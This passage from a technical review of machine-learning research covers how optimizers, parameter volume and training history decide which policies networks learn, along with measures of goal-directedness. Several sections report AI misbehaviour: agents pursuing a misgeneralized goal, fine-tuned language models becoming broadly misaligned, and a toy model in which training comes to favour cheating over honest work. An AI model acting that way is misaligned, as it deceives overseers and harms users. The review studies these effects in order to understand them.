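The two samples matched closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each, and the two probabilities for a common function usually differed by less than a factor of ten, a small gap when an average function has a posterior probability of about 10^−30. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The team found similar correlations for convolutional networks, for a network that classified film reviews, and for several variants of SGD.

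This impressive match may be partly a side effect of high accuracy. At 98% test accuracy, the common functions can differ only in which few images they get wrong. The team also found that errors on different images were nearly independent. Much of the agreement could therefore arise because both methods tend to misclassify the same few images.

Another of their experiments suggests where the agreement stops. When they randomized 20% of the training labels, the posterior became much less concentrated. The functions that appeared in both samples still made up 99.3% of the posterior draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. The optimizer's test error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the posterior. This fits the heuristic argument that differences in volume can outweigh everything else about an optimizer only when they are enormous.

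### Guess-and-check

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) compared SGD with methods that use no gradients. The simplest, guess-and-check, redraws all the weights at random until the network fits the training data. It picks each solution with a probability exactly proportional to the solution's volume. With small training sets, the gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. An earlier paper, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, found that networks trained with eleven gradient methods and two non-gradient methods all generalized far better than a linear model.

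Guess-and-check is practical only for small training sets because the average number of tries grows exponentially with the number of examples. If each guess has a 50% chance of getting each label right, fitting 16 examples takes about 65,000 tries and fitting 32 takes over four billion.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison on training sets of up to 32 images and came to the opposite conclusion. They trace the earlier result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives the network very large outputs. Once such a network classifies the training images correctly, the correct output is far ahead of the other, and the gradient nearly vanishes. With the usual loss for two classes, the gradient is 0.5 when the two outputs are equal, but only about 0.00005 when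 the correct one is ahead by 10. SGD therefore almost stops as soon as the network fits the data. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number doesn't change how these ReLU networks classify an image.

Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard initialization, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same. They also ran SGD on networks found by guess-and-check, and this improved test accuracy in almost every case, even though the networks already made no training errors. At least with so little data, SGD therefore doesn't usually end at the kind of solution that fills most of the volume.

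Wider networks did better under SGD but not under guess-and-check. Width also did not change the chance of fitting the data at random, so Peleg and Hein attribute its benefit to the optimizer. Extra layers made guess-and-check worse and either harmed SGD or made no difference, which suggests that the architecture causes the harm. Chiang and colleagues had concluded that width helps guess-and-check, but they compared networks with similar normalized losses. Peleg and Hein show that normalizing the loss differently reverses that trend.

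### Counting networks by training and test accuracy

Larger training sets require a different method. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use one from statistical physics, treating each parameter as a particle and the logarithm of a volume as an entropy. They mapped the volume of parameters at each combination of training loss and test performance, in networks with up to a million parameters. At low training loss, the states with the most volume generally did better on test data than the ones SGD reached. The published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), adds that the advantage is larger in narrower networks. In an earlier small study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) found that the highest-volume solutions to a toy spiral problem had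 very high test accuracy.

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the contradictory results came from training sets of very different sizes, so they examined the sizes in between. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The volume g(A, Q) is therefore the number of networks that get A training examples and Q test examples right. Their base network has 75,958 weights and so 2^75,958 possible settings, far too many to list.

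They estimated the counts with the Wang-Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the settings and tries to spend equal time at every combination of A and Q:

1. Start with the estimate g = 1 for every combination.
2. Propose flipping a few randomly chosen weights (typically three to nine), which changes the accuracies from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′).
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
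4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, which is about 2.718 at first.
5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root, clear the record of visits and continue.

If the current estimate gives one combination a thousand times as many networks as another, the walk always accepts a move from the common one to the rare one, but accepts the reverse move only once in a thousand tries. This offsets the tendency of random flips to lead to common combinations. The walk visits all combinations about equally often only when the estimates are roughly right up to a common factor, and shrinking f then refines them. The team stopped after taking the square root of f about 17 times. To save time, they ran several walks in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally exchanged networks between them, but the longest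 computation still took 645 hours.

Among networks with no training errors, the count falls steeply on both sides of the test accuracy where it peaks, so a random solution almost certainly has a test accuracy close to that peak. The table compares the peak accuracy with the average test accuracy of the base network when trained by gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at each step, or by SGD, which uses small batches.

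| Data set | Training examples | Random solution | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

With gradient descent, the gap on MNIST shrank from 30.2 to 16.6 and then to 13.5 percentage points. In a few cases the gap grew between 300 and 600 examples. On MNIST, the gap for a network with an extra layer rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points with gradient descent and from 6.5 to 7.1 with SGD. On Fashion-MNIST with SGD, it rose by about one point for the base network and slightly less for the deeper one. These rises, and some of the falls, are small compared with the variation between training runs.

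Gradient training beat random selection by at least 5.4 points in every comparison. On MNIST it did better with 300 examples than random selection did with 600. The gap may also have narrowed partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. With 30 examples, random solutions for the base network on MNIST made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. By that measure the advantage of gradient descent grew, but the ratio for SGD fell, and both ratios fell on Fashion-MNIST.

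Pakman and colleagues suggest that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. That would reconcile the findings of Peleg and Hein with those of Yang and colleagues. But the table doesn't show random solutions catching up, and the suggestion extrapolates from networks with binary weights to ordinary ones.

### A proof that width can defeat random selection

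*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) settles this question for one simplified kind of network. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The matrix has low rank, meaning that it can be built from a few patterns of rows and columns. The learner represents its guess as a product of weight matrices, like a deep network whose activations may be linear. In one experiment, the matrix is 5 × 5 and has 25 entries, so 15 measurements leave ten dimensions undetermined.

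As the weight matrices get wider, the entries of a random product approach independent Gaussian numbers. In the limit, fitting the 15 measurements gives no information about the other ten dimensions, so guess-and-check does no better on them than a network chosen at random. With Gaussian weights, the difference from chance shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. By contrast, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent recovers the matrix well in two-layer linear networks with small starting weights, if the measurements are suitable. Together, these results show that the optimizer is necessary in some cases.

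Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions far more than others. If each factor stretched one direction twice as much as another, ten factors would stretch it about a thousand times as much. A deep random product is therefore close to rank one. If the unknown matrix also has rank one, nearly every random solution that fits the measurements is close to the right answer, and the chance of failure falls in inverse proportion to depth.

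Both theorems have narrow conditions. The width theorem covers activations such as tanh but not ReLU, and it assumes that the required precision on the training data stays fixed as the width grows. The depth theorem needs linear activations and rescaled random weights. The width result is consistent with Madhow and Wang, whose bound also gets worse with width and gives no guarantee once the network is too wide for the amount of data. The effect of depth also depends on the setting, since Alexander and colleagues find that depth helps random selection, whereas Peleg and Hein found that it hurts.

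### What the optimizer adds

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys work on which solutions gradient methods prefer among those that fit equally well. The best-known example concerns linear classifiers. Suppose each class has one training example, at −1 and 3 on a line. Any threshold between them makes no errors, so a random solution could put it anywhere in that range, but gradient descent on the usual loss gradually moves it to 1, which leaves the widest margin on both sides. Peleg and Hein see a similar preference in their networks, where SGD finds larger margins as width increases, while the margins found by guess-and-check barely change.

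Step size also affects which solutions training prefers. Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size η is stable only in directions where the second derivative is below 2/η. If η is 0.1, the limit is 20, and in a direction with a second derivative of 25, each step overshoots and multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1.5. The earlier loss (w1·w2 − 2)² has a largest second derivative of 10 at (1, 2) and about 800 at (0.1, 20), although both settings give the same policy. With η = 0.1, training can settle at the first but not at the second, however much volume surrounds it. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research that links this kind of instability to the flat solutions that training often reaches. How much this preference helps generalization may depend on the data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in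 *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, prove better guarantees for two-layer networks when the inputs lie in a few low-dimensional regions.

Mingard and colleagues measured how much batch size and learning rate matter in their digit experiment. With the Adam optimizer, test error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for 128 and 2.67% for 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14%. The posterior is the same in all four cases, so volume can't explain these differences. They are small, though, compared with the gap between any of these networks and a random function. With a squared-error loss, larger batches did better.

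Adam also rescales each parameter's steps, and Scherlis and Belrose conjecture that this weakens the influence of volume. An optimizer that adjusts for how strongly each parameter affects the output moves more evenly through the space of functions, which partly cancels the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volumes. This would explain why adaptive methods often generalize worse than plain SGD. Mingard and colleagues' results offer little support, since Adagrad, another adaptive method, had a lower test error than SGD (1.53% against 1.88%). But Adagrad also trained for 64 more passes through the data after fitting it, so the comparison isn't a fair test.

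The starting point also matters, as the 13-point difference between Peleg and Hein's two SGD results shows. All of these studies start from random weights, but most language models in use are trained in at least two stages, and the later stages start from the weights the first produced.

### Random search around pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measure the volume of better solutions around a pretrained language model. They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight and test the noisy copies on a task. The solution density is the share of copies that beat the original by at least a chosen margin. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose steadily with model size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The noisy copies were mostly specialists, and those that improved most on one task often got worse at others.

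This suggests a crude training method, which Gan and Isola call RandOpt. It makes up to several thousand noisy copies of the network, scores them on a small training set, keeps the best (typically 50) and combines their answers by vote. With the same training computation, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods on mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry tasks. Voting is important to this result, since a single copy did substantially worse and the standard methods also improved with voting. On networks without pretraining, RandOpt scored close to zero at every size.

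Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random weights have practically no chance of matching even a small trained model such as Pythia 31M, whereas RandOpt can improve a good pretrained model with a few thousand random guesses near its weights. The two tasks differ, because RandOpt only has to improve on existing behaviour. But the same is true of fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model. Fine-tuning usually stays near the pretrained weights, so the volume that matters is the volume close to them. The initialization affects that volume only by influencing which weights pretraining reaches.

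Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, such as waves, lines and sawtooths, small random changes to the weights produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. Without pretraining, small changes had almost no effect on the predictions. After pretraining on straight lines only, the network already predicted lines almost perfectly, so changing the weights could not improve its predictions. The local density therefore depends on what the network has already learned as well as on its architecture.

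Some of the improvements are superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RandOpt raised the score of a model with 3 billion parameters to 86.7%. Of this gain, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had already solved but that the automatic checker had marked wrong because of the answer's format. Newly solved problems contributed 12.3 points.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation for the abundance of specialists. They adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by adding a fixed vector, the same for every input, to each layer's activations. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, matching a standard fine-tuning method that adjusts far more parameters. A fixed vector can't contain a procedure for solving each problem, so the ability must largely come from the pretrained model. If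 such a small change is enough to bring out an ability, random noise has a reasonable chance of producing a change that does so.

None of this shows that fine-tuning chooses among nearby solutions by volume. Guess-and-check reveals what a typical solution is like because it takes the first one that meets a fixed standard, whereas RandOpt keeps only the best few copies. Gan and Isola do report that for some tasks, most random changes improve accuracy. They suggest that this may partly explain why training on random or wrong rewards sometimes helps, because even a step in the wrong direction may then improve accuracy.

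## How training history chooses between policies with equal reward

Policies with the same return in training can behave differently outside it, and the weights left by earlier training may determine which of them further training finds.

### Learning the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

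Their definition requires that the return in the new environment is low and that the agent's trajectories are more probable under a mixture of reward-pursuing agents than under a mixture of unoptimized policies. The second condition distinguishes an agent that runs to the wrong place from one that gets stuck.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and finds that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level is enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Yet if only 2% of levels distinguish the two goals, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most 2% of the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that approximately maximizing expected return permits goal misgeneralization when such levels are rare enough, but approximately minimizing the worst-case expected regret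 does not.

When several goals fit the reward equally well, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although colour and shape had predicted reward equally well in training.

### How a head start grows

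One thing that can break a tie is the policy's own starting tendencies. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a learner that mixes several fixed policies and can change only their probabilities p_i. It sets these with a softmax over adjustable scores η_i. Gradient ascent on expected reward then changes each score at the rate

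dη_i/dt = p_i × (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the policy's expected reward and r̄ is the current average. Policies that earn less than the best reward eventually fade away. Among policies tied for the best reward, the one that starts out more probable gets larger updates, so its lead keeps growing.

Suppose policies A and B both earn a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 20% and 10%, and a third policy earns nothing. Although A and B always earn the same reward, A is about five times as probable as B by the time the learner succeeds 90% of the time, and about 14 times as probable at 99%.

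Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, so luck can create a head start too. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, simulated runs that began exactly balanced between two equally good actions ended up favouring one or the other, depending on which they happened to sample early. Small batches and high learning rates made the runs diverge more. Geodesic also replaced the actions with motives that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs with different initial mixtures of motives then had identical learning curves but generalized differently.

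A higher starting probability can even outweigh a better reward for a while. Geodesic gives the example of a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but could pass all of them by cheating. If the model starts with a 20% chance of attempting a task honestly and a 1% chance of cheating, the formula gives a first update to the honest score about 15 times larger than the update to the cheating score. With enough further training, the model still comes to favour cheating.

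Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model whose earlier training determined how later training would generalize. They fine-tuned Google's small model Gemma 3 1B on a mixture of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt starts with "Distribution: A" and refuses if it starts with "Distribution: B", while "Bob" does the reverse. The fine-tuned model played each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, after which the model almost always played Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63% and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions differed only in their label. When they trained on questions labelled B instead, the model became Bob.

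Alice gets more reward than Bob on A, so this experiment shows the lower-reward policy becoming less likely, rather than one of two policies with equal reward gaining a lead. The mixture is also artificial. But the experiment does show reinforcement learning changing behaviour on prompts it never used, in a direction set by an earlier training stage.

### Mazes with one or two goals

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied the effect of earlier goals without fixing the outcome in advance. Its agents see an 8 × 8 maze as an image, earn 1 for reaching a goal object and lose 0.1 for every other step. The goal is a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. Twelve agents each trained on one of these objects for 3 million steps. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a red or black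 goal for another 3 million steps, producing 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents trained with a worthless "distractor" object in some of their mazes, bringing the total to 298.

Each test maze contained two of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour (green) or a new shape (circle or hollow diamond). Every agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, and Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

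They then tried to summarize each agent's choices with one score per object, using the Elo system from chess. In this system, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The training reward didn't require this consistency. But the consistency doesn't imply foresight, since a network that responded to particular colours and shapes with fixed strengths would also produce consistent scores.

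Shape usually carried over more strongly than colour. Crosses carried over most strongly, and black, which is also the colour of the walls, least. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red objects. The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line shows that this ranking is not universal.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds, though the second stage never rewarded either. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued the shared feature more and the second goal's new feature less. For example, an agent that had already learned to pursue another red object learned much less about crosses from a red cross than an untrained agent did. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably, but Brown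 and Young saw no strong order effect when the goals shared no features.

Each sequence of goals had only one run, and all 96 two-stage agents started from the same 12 first-stage networks. Any quirk of one of those networks could therefore reappear in the eight agents trained from it and look like an effect of its first-stage goal.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates training on those. It works as follows:

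1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten features (four colours and six shapes), with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest.
2. Give the simulated agent ten latent variables u, and let the value of an object be v = φ · Su. The matrix S determines how quickly the agent learns each feature and how learning about one affects another.
3. Make the probability of reaching an object proportional to e^v, with a weight of 1 for reaching nothing.
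4. Simulate a training stage by gradient ascent on p + τh(p), where p is the probability of reaching the goal. The entropy h(p) is highest when p is 50%, so it keeps p from rising all the way to 1.
5. Start the next stage from the values of u at which the last one ended.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust S, τ and the initial value of u to reduce the error.

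The last step fits 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents. Without a distractor, a stage ends when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the final value is 1.43, and the simulated agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

Many settings of the latent variables give the goal this value. They form a flat nine-dimensional surface, which is the fibre of one return in the latent space. Training on a goal can move u in only one direction, Sᵀφ, which leads straight to the nearest point on the surface. Where the simulated agent lands therefore depends on where it started. The table shows the feature values that follow from the fitted numbers for three training histories:

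| Training goals | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

The agents in the first two rows finish with the same training goal and the same 81% success rate. But in a maze with a blue cross and a blue diamond, the first agent should choose the cross in 91% of the episodes where it reaches one of them, and the second in only 39%. Training on the red diamond has already raised the value of red for the second agent, so the red cross starts about halfway to its final value and the cross shape gains less. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

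Brown and Young measured prediction error by the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices:

| Prediction method | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for each result | 0.368 | 0.378 |

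No method that adds up feature values can have an error below 0.125, and latent policy gradients cover nearly 90% of the distance from blind guessing to that limit. They also predict the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs with a clear favourite. Leaving out the first training stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages hardly affects them. At least in two-stage training, what an agent trained on therefore seems to explain its preferences far better than the order does.

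The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits objects defined by a colour and a shape. Goals such as "help the user unless it would harm someone" may not split into features whose values can be added. Brown and Young tested only one architecture and one training algorithm.

### From narrow training to broad misbehaviour

The same problem arises in language models, though less tidily. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The training examples fit both a policy that misbehaves only when writing code and one that misbehaves everywhere, so something other than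 the data must favour the broad policy.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Soligo and colleagues, who found general misalignment much easier to learn than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution lowers the training loss a lot for a small change to the weights, and a stable one keeps the loss low when noise disturbs the weights. This could be evidence about volume, gradient dynamics or pretraining, and the two measures do not separate these explanations. Stability is close to local volume. Efficiency suggests faster learning, but a solution close to the pretrained weights also has more volume under a Gaussian distribution centred on those weights. Because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, pretraining influences both measures.

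Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a narrow solution, in which the model would give bad financial advice but behave well on other topics. No schedule gave substantially better behaviour on other topics at the same or lower training loss. The model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards. The behaviour therefore depends on the starting model, but it also depends on the data, because different training sets made the same model misbehave on different questions.

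Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the explanations more directly in one 14-billion-parameter model. He showed the model identical answers after describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its activations differed. Even before any harmful fine-tuning, the differences lay along similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Removing these persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

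This supports the view that fine-tuning reuses something already in the model. However, removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour, so the intervention may have made the model unable to imitate any bad adviser. Nadaf also started from an instruction-trained model, so the directions need not come from pretraining.

His other measurements give little support to the alternatives. If degeneracy explained the effect, the loss should be unusually flat along the relevant directions in weight space, but it rose quadratically, with about seven times the total curvature of random directions. This does not contradict the stability result, which concerns noise around the fine-tuned solution. The evidence for gradient dynamics is also weak. The first training step on insecure code shifted the model towards misaligned answers only about 7% more than a step on the same code with an educational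 label, and a step on ordinary chat shifted it more than either. After full training, the model trained on the labelled code misbehaved at least as often as the one trained on the unlabelled code.

Training doesn't always find the broad solution, either. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with over 200 billion parameters. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint that showed no significant rise in it. This is evidence against the idea that the broad solution is faster to learn, although their test could have missed a small early rise. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the effect is sensitive to superficial properties of the data. Misaligned models seemed to recover after only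 a few good examples, but this was largely because the examples differed in length.

Some of the clearest evidence that the starting point matters comes from changing the training context. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding a prompt during training that explains away the apparent intent behind bad examples, which keeps the model from generalizing them broadly. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves part of this intervention to an earlier training stage, built around a special marker. Later fine-tuning placed risky advice in the marked context. The harmful behaviour then spread less to other contexts, while harmless features of the same examples, such as being in German or in Shakespearean style, still spread. The earlier stage therefore changed what the model generalized from the later one, although the prompt alone worked better.

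### Patterns that training reinforces everywhere

A policy's starting probability is only part of its advantage, because some patterns also learn faster than others. The essay *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy version of the behavioral selection model, on which patterns of thought spread if they go with high reward. It asks when a model will learn reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how to earn reward and then acting on it. The alternative is a separate set of habits for each task. The expected reward on a task is

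R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability of reward-seeking, s is the average reward when the model does so, and l is the average reward when it relies on local habits. All three can improve with training.

Gradient ascent raises the log-odds of reward-seeking at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l), where p is the probability of reward-seeking, s is the skill at it, and l is the skill at the local habits. If p starts at 1%, this rate is about 25 times slower than at 50% for the same gap in skill. Meanwhile, the policy practises the local habits 99% of the time, so l may catch up with s before p has risen much. Reward-seeking can then stay rare forever, even though it was the better strategy at first.

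Training on many tasks favours habits that transfer between them. Suppose each update that makes reward-seeking more likely on one task also makes it more likely on every other task, by a tenth as much. With 100 similar tasks, reward-seeking is then learned about 11 times as fast (1 + 99 × 0.1), while habits that don't transfer are learned no faster. The time a pattern needs to take off is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability, so one that starts out ten times rarer must be learned about ten times as fast to take off in the same time. The essay's simulations similarly show that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the tasks have to be for it to win.

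The conclusion assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. Nobody has tested either assumption in this model. General skills such as arithmetic also apply to many tasks, so wide use favours them as much as it favours concern with reward. Thinking about reward may also have disadvantages, which the model leaves out.

If a broad "bad adviser" pattern benefits from bad data in every subject, then spreading a fixed amount of that data over four subjects should strengthen the pattern more than the separate effects would suggest. When Nadaf tried this, the log-probability of misaligned answers rose by 12.6 nats more than when he combined four separately trained sets of weight changes. But the log-probability of aligned answers rose too, and the difference between the two moved in the opposite direction from the prediction, by 9.2 nats.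 The model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

### What volume at initialization leaves out

An agent trained only on the red cross and one trained first on the red diamond and then on the red cross choose differently between a blue cross and a blue diamond, although both finish training on the same reward. The volume of a function at initialization cannot explain this difference, because it is the same for both agents. Volume around the weights at the end of the first stage might explain it, but those weights are a result of training history.

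Reversing the order of two training stages is a sharper test of Bayesian accounts. A Bayesian learner that combines the evidence from both stages reaches the same posterior in either order, so no account based on that posterior can explain an effect of order. Brown and Young found such effects when goals shared a feature, but ignoring order barely worsened their predictions. Most of the influence of history in their mazes is therefore compatible with a learner that retains information about both goals but not their order.

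Training history also does not explain why their agents learn crosses more readily than black objects. In latent policy gradients, the matrix S encodes that preference. S is the same for every sequence of goals and presumably reflects the architecture and the way the mazes look. It is still unknown whether such preferences follow from volume, because Brown and Young did not measure how often random networks favour one feature over another.

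## Whether goal-directed policies form a distinct region

The maze agents ranked objects so consistently that it is natural to attribute goals to them. If goal-directed policies are distinct from other policies, that might help predict how often training finds them. They could be distinct in at least three ways: an observer might be able to recognize them from their behaviour, they might take up an unusually large or small share of parameter space, or they might share an internal structure, such as a part that searches for good actions.

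The claims that goal-directed policies are easy to recognize, that they are common and that they share a structure do not imply one another. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two players of tic-tac-toe that play identically. One uses minimax, a search that looks ahead through every continuation and assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. Suppose a dial has 100 settings, of which one loads the minimax player, one loads the table and 98 load players that blunder. Perfect play is easy to recognize because a perfect player never loses, but it is rare on this dial, and the two perfect players work in different ways. Replacing 50 of the blunderers with copies of the table would make perfect play common without giving all the perfect players a shared structure. If "goal-directed" means "runs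 a search", then goal-directed players share a structure by definition, but nobody can tell them from the table by watching ordinary games.

If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the essay's minimax player still plays perfectly because it takes the rules as an input, while the table loses to almost anyone. How much we can infer about a player's structure from its behaviour therefore depends on how varied the situations are.

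### Recognizing a goal from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may treat a system as having goals when doing so helps to predict what it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They watch a triangle move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons, and predict its moves in two ways. A "device" chooses each move from its last move and whatever is in the cell in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some mistakes. Averaging over all devices gives the observed moves a probability M_device, and averaging over all agents gives M_agent. With equal odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

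P(agent | moves) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, the odds still favoured an agent, at about 98,000 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to 1 in favour of a device.

Which description is more probable also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the device description is about a trillion times more probable, but if they may switch goals, the agent description of the same moves is about 700 trillion times more probable.

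MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare goal pursuit with random action instead of with devices. They start from a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score, and ask how much better we can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues high utility. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log 1/|A| ) ]

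Here |A| is the number of actions, and π_β is the most random policy that achieves the level of utility set by β. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting π_β also does so 80% of the time, and the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because it is just as predictable.

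A successful policy scores higher when success is less likely by chance. Suppose the mouse starts in one corner of the open grid and has exactly 20 moves to reach cheese in the opposite corner. Of the 4^20 possible sequences of moves, 184,756 succeed, or about one in six million. A mouse that always succeeds scores minus the natural logarithm of that chance, which is 15.6, whichever routes it prefers. If walls left only one route, it would score 27.7. The measure therefore corrects for the many-to-one map from behaviour to outcome, because outcomes that more action sequences produce score lower.

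MacDermott and colleagues saw the same effect when they enlarged the goal region in a small gridworld. The optimal policy's score for reaching the region fell as the task became easier. But its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it were pursuing only those squares.

The score also depends heavily on which variables the goal can refer to. For example, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. The score also does not separate means from ends well. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy that can affect a result only through an intermediate step scores at least as high for the step as for the result. The score also covers only the situations in which it is measured. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner, a mouse that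 heads for cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner get identical scores for either goal.

### Drawing policies from random rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of drawing a policy. One is to invent a random reward function and take a policy that is optimal for it. The other is to pick an action at random in every state. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

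G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions)

A policy scores above 1 if it is optimal for an unusually large share of reward functions.

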